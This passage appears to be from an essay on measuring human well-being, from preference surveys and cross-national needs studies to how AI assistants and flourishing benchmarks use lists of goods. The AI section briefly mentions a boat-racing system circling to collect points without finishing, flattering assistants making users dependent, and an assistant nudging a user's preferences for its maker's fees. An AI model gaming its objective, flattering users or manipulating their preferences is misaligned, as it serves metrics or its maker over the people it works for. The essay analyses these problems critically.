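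Respondents may still have chosen answers that made them look good. Few parents would want to record, even anonymously, that they chose higher social status over a healthier child. The researchers therefore asked, for each aspect, whether someone might understate how much they want it in order to look good. The answers account for 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and the ranking changes little when their influence is removed.

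The fifteen per cent effect is large at the extremes. On the fitted line, the aspect people are least likely to play down has nearly fifteen times the value of the one they are most likely to play down, having a higher income than others. Some of this gap may be real, since people may care more about their children than about having a higher income than others, and also think it right to do so. A revised abstract by Benjamin and colleagues gives a range of estimates, from those that take the answers at face value to those that probably overcorrect them. It still puts family, money and health first, "not necessarily in this order".

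None of these checks compares the answers with what people do. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment with beef steaks in which shoppers overstated how likely they were to buy one but were fairly accurate about how much more they would pay for a better one. That result is somewhat reassuring, but buying steak is a familiar decision, and nobody has had to trade four points of a child's health for five points of sleep. The researchers acknowledge that people may not be able to imagine some of the changes, and suggest looking for real decisions that involve similar trade-offs.

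The respondents also differ from Americans in general. They are more likely to be under 50, to have finished college and to have no job besides their online tasks, and less likely to be Black or Hispanic or to have a household income above $120,000. The first survey paid $4.50 and took a typical respondent 36 minutes, so people who needed the money may have been more willing to continue, which could have raised the value of financial security. But richer and poorer respondents gave similar values, which makes this worry less serious.

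### People disagree, but groups hardly do

Respondents differ a great deal, even on happiness and life satisfaction, which are among the aspects they agree on most. The typical spread for these is a factor of about two. If it were exactly two, one respondent in six would value another point of happiness at more than twice the median, and another one in six at less than half the median, so the two groups would differ by at least a factor of four. Respondents disagree even more about family health and money.

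Sex, age, income and education explain very little of this. The only clear difference between men and women is that women value not feeling anxious more highly. Older respondents care more about their physical health. Democrats value the fair treatment of women more than Republicans do, and Republicans place more value on having their culture and traditions honoured. The largest differences are between parents and other people, mainly on aspects to do with families.

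The method may understate differences between groups. Most aspects appear in only a handful of each person's choices, so the model fills the gaps using the average of all respondents. This pulls the estimates for individuals towards the overall average, and it may also pull the averages for men and women, or for rich and poor, closer together. But it can't easily explain why individuals still differ so much more than groups do.

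An average can therefore be a poor guide to what an individual values. If half the population gives financial security a value of 1 and the other half gives it 16, the method gives a typical value of 4, which fits nobody. Even if the averages for men and women were similar, 4 would be no more accurate for any of them. A government could use such numbers to weight a list of goods, but it would still have to decide whose weights to follow.

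*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the difference between typical and individual preferences. The study asked a broadly representative sample of Americans, and the language model GPT-5.4, to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without any information about the individual. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first story, two people picked at random will agree only 58 per cent of the time, but a predictor that always picks the more popular story will be right 70 per cent of the time.

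Some disagreement comes from circumstances rather than taste. A man with a bad back may value a point of physical health more than a healthy woman does, but would value it as she does if his back were better. Benjamin and colleagues find that for many aspects, especially health and money, people who have less tend to want more. Kolm thought that all differences in preference would disappear once their causes were included in the description. The survey makes this plausible for some differences, but for other aspects the people who have the most also want the most, as they would if tastes differed.

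This way of separating taste from circumstance can mistake adaptive preferences for tastes. A woman who gives her control over her life a rating of 20 and shows no interest in raising it seems not to value control, even if she has only adapted to having little.

### How the method began

Three of the five economists had developed the method in a 2014 study of about 4,600 Americans. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists, including Sen and Nussbaum. A question might offer a choice between one option "much higher" on family happiness and another "much higher" on health. The well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, and health and financial security were also near the top.

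The newer survey replaced "much higher" and "slightly higher" with numbers, so researchers don't have to guess how big a change respondents had in mind. It also asked people how much of each aspect they already had. The first study treated all respondents as having the same preferences, but the second estimated how much preferences varied.

The 2014 study matters for a theory of justice because respondents voted on imaginary national policies that would affect everyone, as well as making personal choices. In those votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight, 0.39. Freedom of speech and political participation had a weight of 0.29, the same as people's health. Freedom of conscience and belief had a weight of only 0.13.

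### The results beside Rawls's list

Rawls's five headings match what the surveys ask about only loosely. In the newer survey, Benjamin and colleagues deliberately asked about ends, such as financial security, whereas income and most other primary goods are means.

| Rawls's heading | Closest aspects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic liberties | Trust in the courts; free speech; freedom of conscience | National public goods low in 2025; free speech high and conscience low in the 2014 policy votes |
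| Free movement and occupation | Having many options and the freedom to choose among them | Ninth of 108 in the 2014 personal choices |
| Powers of office | Status; power over other people | Status near the bottom in both studies |
| Income and wealth | Financial security | Near the top in both studies |
| Social bases of self-respect | Not facing discrimination | In 2025, Black respondents valued it more than others did |

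Of the primary goods, income and wealth have the best support. The survey didn't ask about money as such, but people who value financial security that highly have good reason to want money. Respondents put little value on earning more than those around them, which fits Rawls's assumption that the parties in the original position don't care how others fare. But people are most likely to play down this aspect, so the result is weak evidence for his assumption.

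The low values for courts and social justice don't show how much respondents cared about these things for strangers' sake. The instructions for the follow-up surveys, reproduced in *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), told respondents to judge public matters only by what they would mean for themselves and their loved ones. To make this clear, the instructions asked them to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two copies of the Earth, while everyone else's life stayed the same.

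Unlike Rawls's parties, the respondents know their own race, which probably helps explain why Black respondents put a higher value on not facing discrimination. A trustee who might be representing any of them couldn't rely on the average answer, because the client might be one of the people with the most to lose.

Rawls's list leaves out family and love, which rank highest in the survey. He has a reason to leave them out, since no legislature can distribute happy marriages, but that reason is weaker for children's health, which depends partly on hospitals and clean air. Rawls could count a children's hospital as income in the form of services, but a parent who lost it would hardly think of it as lost income. The surveys also have nothing close to Rawls's powers of office, since wanting power over other people is different from wanting a vote on the school board.

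### Which claims the choices can support

The surveys bear most directly on the claim that nearly everyone wants certain things. They give good evidence that family, health and financial security are high priorities for many Americans who answer online surveys. But the newer survey can't count the exceptions. Its model uses logarithms, which exist only for positive numbers, so it gives every person a positive value for every aspect. If the friar took the survey and always chose against money, the model would still assign money a very small positive value for him. The 2014 study allowed negative values and found two, for social status and power over other people.

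The surveys give little evidence of what anyone would want if rational, because the answers don't show why someone ignores financial security. A researcher could use the survey to find such people and then interview them. Some may have no settled preference between, say, friendship and money. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking of who is worse off always involves a value judgement. Forcing people to choose doesn't remove the need for that judgement.

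These surveys give only indirect evidence about what people need. Rawls denied that a survey of people's ends could settle what citizens need, and the respondents weren't answering that question. If people in poor health are eager for better health, that is a reason to ask what their poor health prevents them from doing, but a doctor or a social worker would still have to find out.

The results also can't show what is good for the person who chooses. A mother who gives up eight points of her own sleep for one point of her son's health wants him to be well for his sake. She would probably make the same choice even if she knew she would never learn whether his health improved. A simple desire theorist would have to say the improvement benefits her even then, while others would say she had made a sacrifice.

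## Cross-national studies of need and lists drawn up by the people concerned

The choice surveys covered only Americans and recorded only what people said they would pick. Psychologists have studied what happens to people who go without by surveying people in many countries. They ask each person whether she has things such as enough food, supportive friends and control over her life, and how well her life is going. Then they check whether people who have more of these things are doing better.

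### Maslow's needs in 123 countries

In 1943 the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that everyone has the same needs, arranged in a hierarchy. Physical needs such as food come first, followed by safety, love, esteem and "self-actualization", or making full use of one's abilities. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested this idea in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup World Poll data from 123 countries. The poll asked about money, food, shelter, safety, social support, respect, self-direction and a sense of mastery, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*.

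In all regions of the world, people who had met more of these needs tended to be doing better. But the needs that mattered most depended on how Tay and Diener measured "better":

| Measure | Needs most closely linked to it |
|---|---|
| Life evaluation (where people place their lives between worst and best) | Basic needs |
| Positive feelings | Social support, respect |
| Negative feelings | Basic needs, respect, autonomy |

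A market trader who struggles to pay her rent but has devoted sisters might therefore rate her life poorly and still enjoy most days. A list would put her rent first if it were based on life evaluation but her sisters first if it were based on positive feelings, and nobody can determine from the data which measure to use.

Diener concluded that Maslow was largely right about the needs but wrong about the order. People could report good relationships and self-actualization even when they hadn't fully met their needs for food, money or safety. This counts against treating income as a precondition for benefiting from other goods. It doesn't show that poor people can manage without money, since people with good relationships can still go hungry.

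Tay and Diener also found that people rate their own lives more highly when the needs of others in their society are met. Rawls's parties take no interest in one another's shares, but the people they represent may be better off where their neighbours have enough to eat. Something else may explain the finding, though, because countries where most people eat well usually have better hospitals and roads too.

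The result for life evaluation may depend partly on Gallup's question, which asks people to imagine a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to say which step they are on. Earlier research suggested that the ladder makes people think about money and status. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the ladder with a plain question about satisfaction with life as a whole, using answers from 197,036 people in 22 countries.

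In every country, the plain question correlated more strongly on average than the ladder did with eleven other measures of how people were doing. The average correlations with financial security were almost equal, at 0.34 for the plain question and 0.33 for the ladder, but those with close relationships were 0.46 for the plain question and only 0.36 for the ladder. Research that relies on the ladder, as Tay and Diener's did for life evaluation, may therefore make relationships look less important than they are.

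### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed a shorter list. Their self-determination theory holds that everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (close ties with other people). In *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being*, Church, Katigbak and Ching (2013) tested the theory on college students from four Asian countries (China, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines) and four others (Australia, Mexico, the United States and Venezuela).

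The students rated how well they met these needs in their various roles. They also reported their feelings, personal growth and how meaningful their lives were. Asian students reported less autonomy and competence on average, partly because they differed in how independent of others they felt and how readily they accepted contradictions. But meeting the needs predicted overall well-being about equally well in all eight countries.

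This makes it less likely that the theory describes only Westerners. It is weaker evidence about each need separately, because autonomy could matter less in one country and relatedness more, with much the same overall result. The theory also calls these needs a requirement for well-being, which a correlation can't establish. A few thriving hermits would hardly change the correlation, but they would be counterexamples to the claim that everyone needs close ties. And because each student supplied both sets of ratings, a cheerful student may have rated everything highly.

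### How much each need counts

Two people can have the same needs and give them different weights. *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction* (Oishi, Diener and colleagues, 1999) analysed answers from 54,446 adults in 39 countries. On average, someone who was one point more satisfied with their finances, on a ten-point scale, was about a third of a point more satisfied with life. Someone who was one point more satisfied with their home life was half a point more satisfied with life. The link with finances was stronger in poorer countries and the link with home life was stronger in richer ones, as Maslow's hierarchy would suggest. The link with job satisfaction was about equally strong in both.

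Oishi and colleagues then surveyed 6,782 students in 39 countries about more parts of their lives. Finances mattered no more to students in poor countries than to those in rich ones, perhaps because even in poor countries most students have enough to eat. But the importance of satisfaction with oneself and with one's freedom varied between countries. The table gives some of the results, alongside experts' ratings of how individualist each country is, from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how many points of life satisfaction, on a scale from 7 to 35, went with one more point of satisfaction with oneself or one's freedom.

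| Country | Individualism | Oneself | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.55 | 3.02 | 1.31 |
| Norway | 6.95 | 3.09 | 3.15 |
| Egypt | 4.40 | 3.19 | 2.94 |
| South Korea | 2.40 | 2.39 | 1.35 |
| China | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Across all 39 countries, satisfaction with oneself and freedom both counted for more in individualist societies. The pattern was loose, however, and freedom counted for less among American students than among Egyptian students. Individualist countries are also richer, so it is hard to separate the effect of individualism from that of wealth. Once Oishi and colleagues allowed for family income, the link with individualism was only just statistically significant for satisfaction with oneself and fell slightly short of significance for freedom.

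Within a country, what predicts life satisfaction also varies with personal values. In earlier work by the same researchers, satisfaction with grades strongly predicted life satisfaction among people who valued achievement, while satisfaction with friends did among people who valued kindness.

Oishi and colleagues think these differences are a problem for self-determination theory. A student in Seoul may study medicine to fulfil her parents' hopes. Under the theory, that seems to count as outside pressure, so it shouldn't make her happier. A defender could answer that she acts autonomously if she shares those hopes. That reply is reasonable, but it means she could be autonomous while making few decisions alone, and most liberals want more from freedom than that.

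The figures also measure only how much freedom counts when students judge their own lives, not how badly they would fare without it. A Chinese student who has never expected to choose her own career may not think about that choice when asked how satisfied she is. Anyone who concludes that freedom is unimportant to her has assumed that life satisfaction is the right test, and Sen's example of a contented man who can't climb stairs is a reason to doubt that assumption.

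### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study is a larger project that surveys the same people each year about several parts of life. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Their main index averages twelve answers on scales from 0 to 10, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

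Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89, while the United States scored 7.11. Leaving out the two financial questions moves Mexico from fourth place to second. Weighting all the questions equally also affects individual scores. Suppose Grace answers 9 on ten questions but 3 on the two about worrying over bills, food and housing, while Peter answers 8 on all twelve. They both score 8, although Grace is often afraid of losing her home.

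People in different countries may use the scale differently, so Indonesia's higher score than Japan's may not mean that life goes better there. Comparisons within a country are safer. In nearly every country, employed people scored higher than unemployed people looking for work, but the gap was 1.50 points in the United States and only 0.09 in Kenya. People who attended religious services more than once a week scored higher than those who never went, by 2.33 points in Hong Kong and 0.15 in India. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. A list could therefore include work as something that usually goes with a better life, but no single weight for work would suit both Kenya and the United States.

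Some of the most consistent results concern childhood. Adults who said they had been abused as children scored about a third of a point lower on flourishing on average, after allowing for other features of their upbringing, and they scored lower everywhere the survey asked about abuse. This fits Doyal and Gough's view that people need a secure childhood. VanderWeele and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could fully explain the average difference only if it were linked to both abuse and flourishing by a risk ratio of at least 1.74. But unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

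Childhood poverty had less uniform effects. Adults whose families had found it very difficult to get by scored lower on average, but not in Sweden. In the United States and Argentina, financial hardship in childhood was associated with a stronger sense of meaning later. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* uses people's answers in the first round to predict how they were doing in the second. This helps to establish which came first, though an unmeasured factor could still cause both.

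VanderWeele and colleagues limited the main index to individual well-being because they expected cultures to agree less about what makes a good community or government. That makes the index easier to accept in 22 countries, but it leaves out the political liberties that Rawls thought most important.

### Asking people in poverty to write the list

In these studies, researchers decided what to ask about. Joseph Wresinski, who founded the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World, argued that only people who live in poverty know what it means. In 2016 the movement and the University of Oxford began a study in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which people in poverty helped to run the research. Bray, de Laat and colleagues (2019) report in *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* that 1,091 people took part in discussion groups, of whom 665 were in poverty,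 262 worked with poor people and 164 were academics.

The three kinds of participant met separately at first, so that each could work out its own view. As Bray, de Laat and colleagues explain in *Realising poverty in all its dimensions*, groups of people in poverty generally met for 14 hours or more, while some groups of academics and practitioners met for just half a day. A team in each country combined the three sets of ideas and took the result to a meeting of two or three days with members of the groups. The six countries produced 71 "dimensions" of poverty between them. Then 32 delegates spent a week comparing the lists, with richer and poorer countries starting in separate groups. They were surprised at how similar the lists were, and agreed on nine dimensions:

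- **What people lack:** decent work; sufficient and secure income; the material and social goods needed for a decent life.
- **How others treat them:** maltreatment by institutions; maltreatment by other people; failure to recognise what they contribute.
- **What poverty is like:** disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance.

Policy discussions had rarely considered the last six. The United Nations' Multidimensional Poverty Index, for example, covers only education, health and living standards. In Tanzania, a group of men described paying a tax to sell a goat at market and another to take it home unsold. An elderly woman there said her neighbours didn't invite her to weddings because they knew she couldn't contribute money.

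Philosophers had overlooked less of this than policymakers had. Sen mentioned taking part in the life of the community, and Rawls's social bases of self-respect cover much of what participants said about institutions. But Rawls looks mainly at laws and public bodies, and no law kept the woman from the weddings. The list also describes the friar's situation better than an income measure does. He has very little money, but he chose his way of life and his community respects him, so most of the nine dimensions don't apply to him.

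Reversing each item doesn't turn this into a list of goods, because "struggle and resistance" includes courage and sharing food with neighbours, which participants were proud of. The agreement also depended partly on general headings. The team in Bangladesh had listed environmental degradation as a dimension of poverty, and in rural Tanzania lack of water was one. The final report puts both under the environment, one of five factors that make poverty better or worse. This is Soper's problem again, since a heading broad enough for six countries gives less guidance to a Tanzanian village that needs a well.

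### The Individual Deprivation Measure

An earlier project went further towards producing a score. For *The Individual Deprivation Measure*, Wisor, Bessell and colleagues (2015) worked with poor people in 18 communities in Angola, Fiji, Indonesia, Malawi, Mozambique and the Philippines. After a first round of discussions, participants ranked 25 possible dimensions, and the researchers settled on 15. These include familiar ones such as food, water, shelter and education, as well as cooking fuel, family relationships, family planning, freedom from violence, use of time and having a voice in the community.

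The measure scores each person from 1 to 5 on every dimension, with more weight for severe deprivation and for the dimensions that participants thought more important. It scores individuals rather than households because a household's income can look adequate even when the wife eats last. Women interviewed the female participants, usually in separate groups, so that the participants could speak more freely.

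The researchers also asked directly about free time, sexual autonomy, family planning, violence and mobility, because other studies had found that these mattered to women. This was sensible, since a woman who has never had an hour to herself may not think to mention free time. But part of the list therefore shows what participants accepted when prompted rather than what they would have raised themselves.

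Alison Jaggar and Thomas Pogge, the philosophers who started the project, say in its preface that poverty is something people "determine rather than discover". They wanted a measure that they could defend with moral argument and that reflected the values of as many poor people as possible. Their approach is close to Scanlon's conventionalist view, and it makes the list objective in the sense that people could agree to it.

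A list that everyone in a group agrees on may still not match what each of them wants. Bray and colleagues say that people who work out an idea together reach something different from the sum of their separate views. Suppose one woman most wants a sewing machine, another wants her wages on time, and a third wants a splendid wedding for her daughter. They might all agree to put decent work on the list, and the third woman might drop the wedding after hearing how dowries had ruined her neighbours. The final list would not show whether she had changed her mind or was just reluctant to argue.

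The participants weren't a random sample either. ATD Fourth World chose countries where it or a partner already had people's trust, and often found participants through local organisations. That helped it reach people ordinary surveys miss, but people with ties to these organisations may care more than others about respect and solidarity. Researchers could check this by surveying a random sample of poor people in the same places and asking each person privately how much they would give up for each item on the list.

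## Lists of human goods as a standard for AI systems

An AI system that helps people run their lives has to work from some idea of what they want or need, and its designers can't wait for everyone to agree on a list. Suppose Leila, a hospital porter, tells a scheduling assistant to get her as much overtime pay as possible. The assistant can see her calendar and her employer's open shifts. It could add 20 hours to her 40-hour week, earning her an extra 600 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. But she would sleep five and a half hours a night instead of seven and a half, and spend six fewer hours a week with friends. The designers have to decide whether the assistant should simply book the shifts.

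### What an assistant could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that an AI system could follow.

| Target | What the assistant would do for Leila |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Book every overtime shift, even two at the same time |
| Intentions | Book every shift she can actually work |
| Revealed preferences | Book what her past choices suggest she prefers |
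| Informed preferences | Book what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts |
| Interests | Book what is best for her |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by her standards or her society's |

An AI system that follows instructions literally can easily go wrong. Researchers once trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Following people's intentions is better, but people can intend to harm themselves or others. Following their past choices has the same problem, and those choices may also reflect addiction or adaptive preferences. Even a rational, well-informed person could want something self-destructive. Some philosophers reply that certain aims, such as counting blades of grass, are irrational however well informed the person is. Gabriel thinks that idea of rationality is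 too contested to rely on.

Gabriel is more hopeful about interests. Most accounts of well-being, he writes, include goods such as health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. But a correct list of Leila's interests wouldn't settle how the assistant may treat other people. Winning her more shifts by deleting a colleague's requests might be good for her, but it would still be wrong for the assistant to do it. Gabriel therefore wants designers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first having to find the true moral theory. Rawls had much the same aim for a society's main institutions.

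### How preferences became the usual answer

Four years later, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argued that most work in the field still treated human values as preferences. Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then making answers like the preferred one more likely. Behind this lies a model of choice in which better options are more likely to win. For two options, it says:

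P(shift) / P(friends) = exp( β × [U(shift) − U(friends)] )

Here P is the probability of choosing an option, U is what the option is worth to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose the option worth more to them. Suppose Leila has taken the shift nine times out of ten when it clashed with seeing friends. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 9, so β times the difference in worth is about 2.2. If β is 1, a shift is worth 2.2 units more to her than an evening with friends.

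The calculation leaves out why Leila chose as she did. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that putting career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. The model gives 2.2 whether Leila enjoys the work or fears that her supervisor will cut her regular hours if she says no.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A good human assistant would probably mention the lost sleep before booking Leila's shifts. This approach is sensible for a tool with a narrow job, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot that people consult about their marriages, because people disagree about what a good marriage adviser would say.

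Preferences are still the main training signal. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this works for tasks like writing code, where users can soon tell whether an answer is good, but fails for personal advice, where what people like to hear may not help them. They cite one study in which users readily took an AI system's advice but their well-being didn't improve, and another in which flattering systems made users more dependent and less inclined to help other people.

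AI companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Edelman and colleagues object that a principle such as "be helpful" gives a model very little guidance. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, giving them would help her pass, but refusing would help her learn.

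That criticism applies more to a slogan than to a detailed document. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes how behavioural specifications can combine broad objectives with more specific rules and ways of resolving conflicts. A company could write, for example, that an assistant should mention a serious harm to the user's health once and then do as she asks.

### Proposals that start from what is good for people

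If you ask people what they want from AI, many will name something like a cure for cancer. They want the cure because they want people to be healthy, and a treatment that removed every tumour but left patients just as ill would disappoint them. Lists that people make quickly tend to mix means with ends. This mistake matters more when a machine uses the list, because it may keep pursuing the means after they have stopped serving the end. Leila's instruction has the same weakness, since she presumably wants the overtime pay as a means to something else.

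Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, on the grounds that a life lacking even one of them falls short of human dignity. They ask what an AI tool's designers have assumed about conversion, meaning what users must already have to benefit from the tool. Their main example is a widely used algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. It estimated medical needs from what patients spent on health care, which works only for people who can get care.

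This question is useful for any tool with a clear purpose. Ratti and Graves also apply it to an imagined service that delivers meals to people with diabetes, some of whom may have no freezer or microwave. The question is less useful when capabilities conflict, a problem they avoid in their example by considering only health.

Edelman and colleagues offer tests, rather than a fixed list, for what counts as a value. One test admits only what is part of living well, so it excludes mere means such as acquiring wealth. They also test whether a value guides real practices, holds up from many points of view, or improves on the value it replaces.

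They also describe using a language model to interview people about what they value in hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews are meant to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what each person would pay attention to when making the decision. This is a better way to learn about someone's values than counting their clicks. But somebody still has to judge what is part of living well, and a man who lives for his coin collection might disagree with that judgment.

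Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take their list from research on flourishing. It covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. They decline to choose between hedonist, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories because they think the goods central to each theory support one another. For example, virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. Goods often do support one another, but people mostly need advice when they conflict, as Leila's pay and friendships do.

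### Preferences that the system helped to form

Leila's preferences become a worse guide to what benefits her if the assistant influences them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes this argument about a future economy in which AI can do much of the valuable mental work. An AI system that recommends, persuades and makes some options easier than others helps to produce the choices it then satisfies. This makes those choices weaker evidence of what benefits people, although economists often treat choices as such evidence.

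Suppose the assistant's maker earns a fee on every shift, and the assistant tells Leila each evening how much more her colleagues earned that day. Two months later she wants more overtime, and she gets it. If we measured benefit by satisfied preferences, the assistant would seem to be serving her better than before.

Ruan would judge an AI system by what it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish. The list covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and large gains in one area can't make up for falling below a minimum in another. Ruan also holds that agency requires real options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the freedom to revise one's aims, and a say in how the system is governed.

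The problem with relying on Leila's preference is that the assistant's maker can improve its results by changing what she wants, without doing her any good. Outside influence alone doesn't make a preference worthless as evidence, because parents and advertisers were shaping people's wants long before AI. If Leila understood what the nightly messages were doing, could turn them off, and still wanted the overtime, her preference would be decent evidence again. Ruan's argument is therefore a better reason to check how a preference arose than to replace preferences with a list. A list that includes life satisfaction could have the same problem, since a persuasive system might also change how satisfied people say they are.

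### Testing models against a list

Researchers have begun to score AI models against lists of human goods. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first five come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and chose things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake. Finances are included because they help sustain the rest. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than part of it.

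More than three-quarters of the questions have a fixed right answer, and many come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The others ask for advice, and language models grade the answers while playing the role of experts such as financial professionals. The overall score is a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. Scores of 90 and 40, for example, average 65 but have a geometric mean of 60.

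OpenAI's o3 came first among 28 models, with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 on finances and 43 on faith. The decision to include faith lowered its total from 78 to 72.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a revised set of 807 questions and scored the models by both a general standard and a Christian one.

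| Dimension | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |
| Overall | 78 | 61 |

One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model suggested journaling, therapy and letting go of resentment for one's own sake. That answer scored well by the general standard but badly by the Christian one, which favoured an answer about God's grace, prayer and scripture. Neither grade shows which answer would have helped the person more. The scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. By the general standard, o3 scored 72 on the first version and 84 on the revised one.

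Both versions grade single replies, but people often talk to these systems at length. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user that continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies. The paper also acknowledges that no definitive list of human outcomes is attainable.

A test can avoid some of this disagreement by asking whether people could act on the advice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Sen's distinction between having a right on paper and being able to use it. It contains 400 requests for help, written from conditions documented in human rights reports, and the model has to infer the main obstacle in each. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

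A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5. All 15 models scored higher for understanding the person's situation than for giving usable advice, by an average of 0.81 points. GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest on both, at 4.41 and 4.17, but only 3.08 for how safe its advice was to follow. Kimi-K2.6's advice was much less usable, at 3.11, but almost as safe, at 3.06. When a Pakistani child in debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, models recommended mindfulness and clear communication with his father.

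These results are easier to defend than the flourishing scores, because recognising that the child can't talk his way out of bondage doesn't require a theory of the good life. People from 37 countries checked 200 of the requests and correctly recognised the situation in 189. But the scores are still a language model's judgements of written advice, and nobody measured what happened to anyone who followed it.

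### What each standard would advise Leila

The main standards give Leila's assistant different advice.

| Standard | Advice |
|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Book all 20 hours, since she nearly always takes the shift |
| Informed preferences | Explain what so little sleep may do to her, then book what she still wants |
| Primary goods | Book all 20 hours, since her income rises and her other primary goods stay the same |
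| Capabilities | Find out whether she is free to refuse, and protect her health |
| Objective list | Book fewer hours, so that she keeps time for her friends |

Advice based on primary goods looks bad, but Rawls never meant his list for advising individuals. It is better suited to judging the wages and labour laws that make a porter want a 60-hour week.

On the capability standard, it matters whether Leila has a choice. If she is saving for a holiday and can stop next month, she is like the man who fasts when he could eat. If she needs the money for rent, she is more like the man who has no food, and telling her to sleep more would be as useless as recommending mindfulness at the brick kiln. The assistant could do more for her by looking for better-paid shifts or help with her housing costs. Even if she chose the overtime freely, months of poor sleep could damage her health and leave her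 able to do less later.

An objective-list theorist can say that time with friends is good for Leila even if she doesn't miss it, and that money is only a means. But without weights, an objective list can't show whether she should work five hours of overtime or ten. Fletcher's list omits health, so lost sleep would count only through its effects on things like her mood and friendships. Parfit's sample list includes being a good parent, so it gives her a reason to work the overtime if it pays for her daughter's nursing course.

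Most of this disagreement depends on facts Leila left out, such as what the money is for, how long she plans to work extra hours, and whether she can say no. The assistant could ask her. If she says she needs 4,000 dollars by March and will then go back to normal hours, the assistant should probably book the shifts. It would be different if she drove an ambulance, because her tiredness could endanger her patients and other people on the road.

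### Paternalism and who writes the list

Leila is an adult who didn't ask for advice about her friendships. She knows more about her life than the assistant does, and she is the one who will be tired. These are good reasons to follow her preferences even when they seem unwise. Anderson and colleagues also note that people can resist guidance when it is heavy-handed. And because more than a billion people use AI systems, a mistaken list could push all of them in the same direction, whereas people left to themselves make different mistakes.

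Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an opt-in well-being mode. A user could pick a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks them through with her, or a "coach" that challenges her. The system would have to explain any pushback, and she could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition".

This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because a coach that Leila chose would hold her to her own aims. Anderson and colleagues weaken it by comparing the system to a parent who refuses a child candy. Their comparison with a therapist is better, since an adult client can leave. But anyone who never picks a mode gets the default, which the company chooses, and the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to ask for one.

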